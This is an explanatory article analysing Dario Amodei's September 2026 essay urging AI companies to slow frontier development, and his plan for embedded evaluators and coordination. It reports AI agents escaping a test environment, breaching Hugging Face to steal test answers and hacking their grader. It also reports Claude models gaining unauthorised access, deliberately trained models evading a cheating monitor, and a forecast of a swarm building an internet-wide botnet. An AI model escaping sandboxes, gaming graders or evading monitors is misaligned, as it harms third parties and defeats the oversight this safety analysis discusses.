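# Dario Amodei's September 2026 case for slowing frontier AI

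## The events that led to the essay

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on his website on Saturday 12 September 2026. It argues that companies must improve their most capable AI models more slowly so that safety work has time to catch up. Amodei calls this "pacing" and distinguishes it from a pause. Companies would keep training models, but they would take adequate time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Eight months earlier, Amodei had dismissed any substantial slowdown as untenable.

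### Amodei, Anthropic and its rivals

Amodei started out as a biologist. He moved into AI in 2014 because he had come to think it would be the most effective way to speed up medical research, as he recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and by 2016 he was also working on AI's risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in 2021, when its founders quit OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic has pitched itself ever since as more safety-minded than the other leading AI companies.

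Anthropic's founders wanted a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it too fast. Amodei argues that if careful people refuse, the world loses the benefits or authoritarian powers get there first, and that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic would therefore show that a careful company can also succeed commercially, and push its rivals to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The drawback is that Anthropic has to race to stay near the front, because otherwise no one would care what example it sets.

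Anthropic's chief rival is OpenAI, but it also competes with Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceX and several Chinese companies. In September, Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning, with two profitable quarters in a row, while both it and OpenAI prepared to list on the stock market.

### Some terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. The models that qualify change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-5.6 Sol. By early September, the company had released GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

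*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that this failure may not show until the system has more autonomy or capability. Good behaviour in a weak model is therefore limited evidence of how a strong one will behave.

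An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, run by its developer or an outsider. Companies rely on evaluations when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The tests can go wrong. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and breached another company, Hugging Face, to steal the test's answers.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems take over a growing share of the work of designing and training their successors. If each generation helps produce the next one sooner, progress compounds, and safety research that still depends on people to read, check and think may fall behind. Anthropic reported in June that Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. This shows that part of this process is under way, but not that Claude could direct the research, since writing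 code to someone else's plan is easier than choosing the plan.

### Amodei's position from January to June

Amodei published his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, put its length at 20,000 words. Axios, which had an advance copy, quoted in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) his belief that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei thought the odds of getting through it were good if people acted decisively.

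Amodei wrote that the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable", and he gave two reasons. First, building powerful AI takes little more than the right data and a great deal of computation, so it is hard to keep anyone from doing it. Second, even if every company in the democratic world slowed down, whether by mutual agreement or by government order, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody can enforce a deal.

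He had held the second view for some time. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the claim that China would jump ahead of a slower United States "absolutely correct". But he added that both sides would have reason to push on unless there was very strong evidence of danger. His pessimism was about what governments and companies would be willing to do, which strong enough evidence might change.

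Another objection was that a slowdown might not be useful. In September, Amodei wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and that studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. So in January 2026 he proposed a mild remedy. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted his view that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", meaning laws that make frontier companies disclose their safety practices.

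A month later Anthropic applied the same reasoning to itself. On 24 February it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an earlier commitment to pause AI development (Anthropic, 2026). The policy, first published in September 2023, was a voluntary framework that set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

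*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In place of the pause, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provision for external review, and recommendations for the whole industry.

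Anthropic's explanation for withdrawing its promise is a respectable argument about incentives, and Amodei had made the same argument about countries in January. But a promise to stop when safety falls behind is only worth having if it holds when stopping would hurt, and Anthropic withdrew the promise because stopping would hurt. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had given up on company safety promises altogether. Anyone who later asks rival companies for commitments, as Amodei did in September, has to answer that complaint, which may be one reason his plan begins with checks by outsiders.

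By June, Amodei wanted binding law, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency had been the right request while the dangers were still unclear, but that they had now arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had, he wrote, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. Companies would also have to protect their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

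The June plan went far beyond transparency, but it did not yet propose limiting the speed of AI development. It gives the government power over a model only when a company wants to deploy it. A company whose model failed could keep it in-house, continue training it and, presumably, use it to help build the next one. Recursive self-improvement happens largely inside the company, so a check at release would catch it late, if at all. Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, "perhaps relatively soon", and that harsher measures might then be necessary, but he thought policymakers should not get ahead of themselves for the moment.

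### The July statement

On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which later gave Amodei's essay its name. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces it in full. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They added that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. Their one request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

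The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) captured a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories were a small share of the workforce, about 10 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind, according to a launch-day estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts. Seniority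 partly makes up for this, since the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Amodei and several of his co-founders.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so it was not a revolt of staff against management. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, complained that "emerging risks" could mean the security failures of that month or the end of humanity, depending on the reader. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought the signatures justified it. The signatures show wide agreement that somebody should build the tools, but because of the ambiguity they show much less about how dangerous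 the signatories think AI is.

Amodei could sign the request without abandoning what he had written in January. He had said then that a slowdown would fail because there was no way to enforce it, and the request was for governments to start building one.

### The week of publication

In early September, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in a blog post that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

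On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI much smarter than any human.) The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon complained that the companies' safety work is too weak for the pressure it is under, but did not call it fake. He also complained that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

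According to Mills (2026), who interviewed him in *Scoop*, Coxon had spent three years in the industry but only four months at Anthropic. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

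The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. That figure is a personal judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. He also wrote, about his own field of work, that Anthropic was trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". Coxon and Hubinger had both signed the July statement.

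Joe Benton, a former member of Anthropic's safety team, published his account on Friday 11 September. He had left a fortnight earlier, although press reports presented his departure and Coxon's together, and was about to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain his decision sooner than he had planned. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that just keeping AI progress at its current speed could be a win. He thought engineers could build the technical mechanisms to do this, but that companies lacked political support and legal protection, because agreeing to restrain themselves together would risk prosecution under competition law. He doubted that political will would develop while the public couldn't see what happened inside the companies, and he wanted independent assessors to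 provide that information.

Amodei's essay appeared the following day. Like Benton's post, it names METR as a possible embedded evaluator and asks for government help with forms of coordination that are legally difficult. The resignations did not necessarily prompt the essay, though. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over "the last few months". ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that, on the day the essay came out, Anthropic already had plans to give evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. That level of detail suggests, but doesn't prove, that the plans were more than four days old. The uproar may well have affected the essay's timing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post.

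In July the signatories had asked for the means to slow down later if necessary. Amodei now thought it was necessary. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He proposed, among other measures, a mutual agreement between companies in democratic countries. In January he had said that authoritarian countries would ignore such an agreement.

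## Why Amodei concluded that safeguards were falling behind

Amodei changed his mind because he no longer believed that companies could deal with the risks just by investing more in prevention. He thought they would also have to improve capabilities more slowly, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He warned that some of his three steps might be much harder to achieve than others.

He wrote that two things had convinced him, the recent speed of progress and the Hugging Face incident. Neither is a reason to slow down without some further assumptions, which he makes in other parts of the essay. Set out in full, and close to his own wording, the argument is:

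1. Since roughly the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI.
2. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were misaligned, and a swarm with greater capabilities and similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage.
3. Investment alone will not fully address the risks, because prevention also needs time to keep up with capabilities.
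4. Researchers can learn so much from today's models that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.
5. If companies slow down together, they can take this time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the lead of the United States.
6. Therefore companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI capabilities.

Amodei did not promise that Anthropic would slow down unilaterally. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, points out that Anthropic's only immediate commitment, to admit outside evaluators, does not reduce the rate of its training runs.

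### The speed of progress

Amodei attributes most of the acceleration to recursive self-improvement, which he says is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. In *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, the Dutch blogger Jeroen Vonk (2026) connects this with Anthropic's statement in June that the code it produced per quarter had increased eightfold. That increase is a sign that AI is doing more of the work, but it does not show that the models are improving faster.

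Amodei made a similar but weaker claim in the interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"*. Exponential growth can continue for years at the same doubling rate, whereas in the essay he wrote that the pace changed in the summer.

Amodei fears that recursive self-improvement, left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", though he does not say that it already has. He adds that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The phrase "if at all" goes further than the rest of his argument, which is for more time between one generation of AI and the next, because it leaves open whether AI should build its successors.

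Safeguards will fall further behind if AI helps capabilities research more than it helps safety research, and there are reasons to expect this. A developer can see from a test score that a model has become better at programming, but a good score on a safety test may only mean that the model has learned to pass the test. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, the blogger Brittney Ball (2026) reports Amodei's own view that more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding real problems. Safety results therefore need more checking than capability results, especially for the strongest models.

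### The incident and the botnet forecast

Amodei grants that the Hugging Face incident hurt no one and did very little economic damage, but he worries about how OpenAI's agents behaved. He writes that they acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He then considers what more capable agents could do if they behaved this way.

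He fears that 6 to 12 months from the time of writing (March to September 2027, counted from publication), a swarm like this might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one party's control, and a persistent one survives its victims' efforts to remove it. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and says it would keep increasing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

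Amodei said that a swarm could do this, but he did not predict that one would or attach a probability. Some news reports made the claim sound more urgent. Franzen's article opens by saying that a swarm could seize computers across the internet "within half a year", and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* gives the timing as "in as little as six months". Both phrases give only the near end of Amodei's range, although Franzen quotes his whole sentence further down. Brittney Ball understates the claim, writing that a swarm could build a persistent botnet. Criminals have been building botnets for decades, and taking over the entire internet with one would be far harder.

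The sports and technology writer Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable". This criticism is partly fair to Amodei's forecast. If September 2027 passes without a giant botnet, he could reply that the capability existed but no misaligned swarm happened to use it. However, researchers can check the forecast by letting agents loose on an isolated network to test the capability itself. Sharp's better objection is that such fears assume people will be powerless to intervene or to use technology in their own defence. How much of the internet a swarm could take over depends on the defenders as well as the attackers, and the defenders will also have stronger AI. Amodei's forecast therefore holds only if attackers gain on defenders, and he gives no argument for that where he makes the forecast.

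He also assumes that misalignment will stay at a "similar level" while capability rises. That assumption may be wrong, because companies can learn from their accidents and OpenAI had deliberately reduced its agents' safeguards for the test. Amodei replies that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

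Anthropic's own record gives this some support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evidence is weaker than in OpenAI's case, because the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had in fact connected it to the internet. Still, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as a failure of operational security. The company had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models but had not managed to remove them, as one would expect if misalignment carries over from one model to the next.

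In August, however, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had given a much calmer assessment. It claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". The two documents are compatible, because the report assesses existing models and Amodei is worried about their successors. The report lists among its limitations that "capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale", so its low estimate for today's models may not hold for next year's.

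### Which safeguards are behind

The phrase "time to keep up" suggests that prevention in general is falling behind. In discussing particular safeguards, Amodei mixes current faults with things he fears or would like to see. The wording on outside checking comes from a passage that Brittney Ball quotes, and the wording on security comes from one that Vonk quotes.

| Safeguard | Amodei's wording | What he is claiming |
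|---|---|---|
| Understanding and control | AI progress "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" | A danger if nobody checks recursive self-improvement |
| Alignment of models and training processes | Companies should "take adequate time to align and safeguard their models" | Alignment needs more time, and outsiders should examine "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models |
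| Outside checking | "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" | A fault in Anthropic's reporting now |
| Security | "reasonably diligent, but not well enough" | A fault in Anthropic's filtering of training environments, and one cause of its incidents |
| Public deliberation | "society must have a say in how this technology is used" | More time for debate would be good |

According to Vonk, Amodei also acknowledged that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models, despite all their progress. So a company may be able to show that a model behaved well in its tests without being able to explain why, which makes it hard to predict what the model will do in a situation nobody tested.

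The admission about security involves training environments, which are automatically scored tasks used to train models. If the scoring has a loophole, a model can be rewarded for cheating. Anthropic tried to filter out the faulty environments but missed some. Security and alignment overlap here, because sloppy engineering during training can teach a model bad habits that it later repeats in real computer systems.

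Amodei argues that a company's reports on its own models, however thorough, are no substitute for independent checks. Anthropic's already run to hundreds of pages, but the company decides what goes into them. He wants outside evaluators to provide a "second opinion free of commercial incentives", as quoted by Karpf. Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how much this can matter. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests and found three cases. In August, gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator, led Anthropic's staff to discover that they had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

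Some readers drew conclusions that went beyond the essay. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, summarised it as a warning that "some important safety features may be missing", but Amodei was writing about methods that work less well than they should and the time needed to improve them. Vonk inferred that the models inside the laboratories are a generation ahead of those on sale, and added that Amodei "says as much, in other words". Vonk's inference is reasonable, because the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one that OpenAI never meant to release, but Amodei's argument does not depend on it.

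### Why a slowdown made little sense in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei objects that nobody could have made good use of the extra time. Alignment research is largely experimental, so it needs models that can misbehave, and the models of 2023 could not even act coherently as agents.

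Amodei argues that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. In one study he links to, for example, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments with known loopholes. By the end, Vonk reports, 40 percent of its attempts involved some form of cheating. The researchers then gave it a hard mathematical proof to write while a monitor watched for a particular cheat. According to Brittney Ball, the model tried to get around the controls in 38 percent of sessions under one prompt and 86 percent under a more aggressive one, compared with 0 and 2 percent for the version they had started from. Because the researchers made this model misbehave on purpose, the figures do not measure how often the Claude on sale does such things. But the researchers were able to produce misalignment in the laboratory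 and measure it against a comparison model, which nobody could have done with the models of 2023.

Amodei's comparison of the 2023 models with bacteria could also apply to today's models. If the 2023 models were too primitive for researchers to learn anything about the 2026 models by studying them, the 2026 models may be too primitive for researchers to learn anything about those of 2028. His argument depends on models having crossed some threshold between 2023 and now, and he can point to one, because models have begun to deceive, cheat and attack other systems. Researchers can therefore test methods of preventing deception on models that deceive people, though these methods may still fail on a model that deceives much better.

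Amodei's reply to the 2023 letter also works only for technical research. He now argues for slowing down partly because society needs time to deliberate about how people use AI. That deliberation did not require strong models. Governments could have used six months in 2023 to start setting up inspectors or to begin talks with other countries, and slow institutions gain the most from an early start. Amodei himself had complained in June about how slow they are, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

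In January, Amodei (2026) had raised a different objection to the calls of that period, complaining in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them". The two objections are related because models too weak to be worth studying were also too weak to provide evidence of danger. The Hugging Face incident changed this by providing both a warning and a source of data.

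### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei wrote that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Companies would keep training models throughout rather than stop work, but AI would reach those levels later than it otherwise would.

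Such a delay would require a large slowdown. If a critical level is one year away at the present rate and progress is steady, companies would have to halve their speed to gain one extra year and cut it to a third to gain two. Amodei does not say that the botnet marks a critical level, but if it does and is only six months away, gaining two extra years would mean advancing at a fifth of the present speed. He promised that progress would "still seem fast". That may be true even at a fifth of a very high speed, but the slowdown would be much larger than the word "pacing" suggests.

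He names four areas of work that would benefit, as Brittney Ball reports:

- Operational excellence, meaning better monitoring, better sandboxes (sealed environments in which to test a model), cleaner training environments and fewer problems with data.
- Alignment, meaning training models to behave well.
- Interpretability, the science of working out what happens inside a model, which Amodei compares to an fMRI scan of an AI's brain.
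- Testing and evaluation, meaning a wider range of tests, so that it is harder for a capable model to hide its problems.

Safeguards do not all need time for the same reason. A company could fix a misconfigured test now by taking more care, so a slower pace would help only because people make mistakes when they hurry. Interpretability needs discoveries, which nobody can schedule, but according to Vonk, Amodei estimates that a focused effort could improve it a great deal in one to two years.

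Amodei had used almost the same figure in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote of AI progress, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He wanted controls on the export of AI chips to China, partly because a secure American lead might give interpretability an extra one to two years to mature. If the United States and China reached the frontier together, Amodei argued, geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown impossible. By September 2026 he wanted to slow AI progress as well as steer it, but he was still asking for a year or two. Seventeen months of research had not shortened the estimate. It may be a guess that will sound just as plausible in 2028, or the models may have grown more complicated as fast as researchers learned to understand them, which would support his case for slowing down.

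Brittney Ball objects that all four areas produce knowledge that stays inside the company, which she calls "pacing without publishing". As an example, she cites Anthropic's security guide for users, which does not mention the evasion techniques its researchers had published two weeks earlier. Her objection counts most against the appeal to public deliberation, because extra time does little for a public debate if the public learns nothing during it.

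### Which premises the conclusion needs

Amodei's argument is that slowing down is worthwhile if AI would otherwise become able to do catastrophic damage before companies can reliably prevent it, and if a slowdown delays the danger by more than it delays the prevention. This reasoning would hold even if several of his other claims were false.

Safeguards could be falling behind even if Amodei is wrong about recursive self-improvement. If progress were just as fast because companies had bought more chips, safety research would have as much trouble keeping up. Even steady progress can be too fast. Recursive self-improvement does add a reason not to wait, because if each generation of AI helps to build the next one sooner, companies that put off slowing down will have less time to do it.

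The botnet is only an example, and another disaster would support Amodei's argument equally well, but the timing matters more. If catastrophic capability were ten years away, companies could continue at full speed for several years and do the safety research along the way. His conclusion that they must slow down now therefore requires the danger to be fairly near. Three years would be near enough, so the conclusion could hold even if the forecast of 6 to 12 months is wrong.

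Amodei's argument depends on the general claim that developers do not yet know how to stop misaligned behaviour and that more capable models will continue to show it. The Hugging Face incident is the most dramatic evidence that capable agents can be badly misaligned, and Anthropic's four cases are milder evidence, but his argument could stand without the incident. He needs the general claim because, if alignment improved by itself as models became more intelligent, there would be no reason to slow down and wait for better safeguards.

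Amodei's case also depends on the extra time being useful, which is the part he argues for least. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the disagreement well in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic can probably manage if AI safety mainly requires operational excellence and people who care about it, but if the problems go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone". A year or two would help a lot in the first case but might only postpone the disaster in the second. After Amodei's follow-up essay in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei still asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence makes the missing argument harder to ignore. Amodei can answer that he only claimed to reduce the risk and that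 extra time is more useful to people who have no plan, which is a good answer as long as somebody can find a plan in the time available.

The claim that companies can slow down without losing their commercial advantage depends on their doing it together. Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause because it thought that pausing alone could make the world less safe, so Amodei can hardly drop this premise. A reader could also accept everything else he says and doubt that his plan would produce a slowdown. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Canadian blogger Stephen Downes wrote that it was not clear to him that the proposed measures address the risk.

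Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks slowing down may cost the leading companies less than it appears to. He believes Amodei's concern for safety is sincere, but argues that rapid improvement in models has created several business problems for their developers, which slower progress would ease. This is Thompson's own conclusion, and it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. If he is right, an agreement among companies is more likely, and outsiders have a reason to check the companies' account of the danger for themselves.

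The harm to everyone else is harder to dismiss, and it follows from Amodei's own optimism. He says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If slower progress in AI delayed those cures by a year or two, people would die whom they would have saved. Amodei has to believe that the reduction in risk outweighs those deaths. He wants a "balanced rate" that keeps AI safe while still achieving its benefits, but where he argues for an extra year or two, he does not weigh the delayed cures against the reduced risk.

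## The three steps Amodei proposed

Amodei defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they have, while training and technical progress continue. The definition sets no speed, so how soon a company could move on would depend on how quickly it finished its safety work. Amodei evidently expects adequate time to be longer than companies take now, since he says they must slow down.

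Amodei wants to slow the improvement of models, whatever method companies use. The employees' July statement was narrower. *should we pace ai self improvement*, by the policy researchers Fist and Khan, quotes their request, which was only about "automated AI development". The difference would matter to anyone drafting a rule, because a company could obey a limit on automated research, hire more people and buy more chips, and perhaps improve its models just as fast.

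Someone also has to decide how much time is "adequate". Amodei's three steps would involve outside evaluators in that decision first, then rival companies and their governments, and finally foreign powers.

| Step | Who must act | What they would do | Law or agreement needed | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access | None for a volunteer, a law to compel the rest | The evaluators publish their findings |
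| 2. Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies, with government help | Agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress | Regulation, plus voluntary standards with a possible antitrust waiver | Embedded evaluators |
| 3. Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Agree on restrictions, beginning with a ban on AI for biological weapons | International agreements | No method given |

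### Embedded evaluators

Each frontier company would let in a team from an outside body such as METR. The team would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. It would also report incidents and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produces them. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its rivals did, and offered the evaluators desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops. They would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without Anthropic's control over the content, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

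The evaluators' right to publish has limits. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, lists four grounds on which Anthropic could remove material: security, legal reasons, commercial sensitivity and third-party confidentiality. Commercial sensitivity could cover a great deal, because a company's training methods are among its most valuable secrets. But the evaluators could also say publicly when a redaction mattered. This may be more useful than the right to publish, since readers who know that something important is missing can discount the rest of a reassuring report.

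Amodei wants outsiders to see training as well as finished models, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why. Until recently, evaluators often received a model only shortly before its public release. By then a misaligned model might already have done harm inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Testing the model alone also cannot show whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model is running. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has a stake in this conclusion. The Hugging Face incident still supports the conclusion, because the model that led the attack was never meant for release, and tests before release don't help with such models.

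Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that banks listen to them because they fear enormous fines. His objection is strong against what Anthropic did in September, when it invited evaluators in voluntarily. It is weaker against the full proposal, because Amodei also calls on governments to require the other frontier companies to do the same. But a law that made companies admit evaluators would not by itself let the evaluators stop anything. An AI company that ignored METR would face a critical report rather than the regulator a bank would face.

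Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects that evaluators who earned a fifth as much for similar work would end up applying to Anthropic, and that if they earned the same, the money would come from people deeply invested in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced in October that a METR team had begun work, said that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. That rule removes one conflict of interest but doesn't address evaluators who hope to work for the company.

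Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying "any pacing commitments", but in September Anthropic had made no commitments about its own speed. METR could check whether the company followed its safety practices, but not whether it kept to a promised pace.

### Coordination among companies in democracies

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would make such a promise by agreeing on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

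According to Parekh, Amodei wants to pursue this in two ways at once. One is regulation that covers every frontier company in the United States, so that none loses business by being careful. The other is voluntary industry standards, with the government as mediator and possibly an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid. Regulation would not require the companies to agree among themselves, but legislation can take years, and voluntary standards could begin sooner.

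Amodei prefers standards based on checkpoints, which are levels of capability at which a company has to show that its model is safe enough before going further. In his example, a model that can defeat common sandboxing would need certified alignment properties before the company releases it. This reasoning is sound because a sandbox protects the outside world from a badly behaved model only while the model cannot get out. Once it can, people depend on the model behaving well, so someone should check that it does before release.

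He thinks companies could more easily game a limit on the ingredients of progress, such as the computing power they use for training or the amount of AI research they leave to AI. A company with a fixed allowance of computing power can look for training methods that get more out of it. A limit on AI's share of the research would have to distinguish between letting Claude finish a function and letting it plan the experiment, and the company would know far better than any inspector which its staff were doing.

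Checkpoints can be gamed too. A company that wants to avoid reaching one has little reason to look hard for the ability that triggers it. The model may also undermine the test, since Apollo Research lists "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the reasons not to rely on tests of a finished model. Amodei's preference for checkpoints is therefore a preference for the measure that is harder to cheat, and the remaining risk of gaming adds to the case for having evaluators watch the whole of training.

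In December, Anthropic and OpenAI were still discussing what to measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that companies adopt common limits using pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss indicates how well a model can compress text, and in effect predict it, after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. As he describes it, loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models considerably more capable.

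The word "unchecked" in the second step could mean progress that nobody restrains or progress that no outsider has examined. In a CBS interview broadcast the day after the essay appeared, Amodei leaned towards the second meaning. He compared embedded evaluators to food inspectors, according to Long Yue's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. The interviewer asked whether inspectors could keep up with a technology that changes so fast. Amodei replied that one thing they could do was tell the companies what speed they can keep up with, and that this might be one factor in setting a limit.

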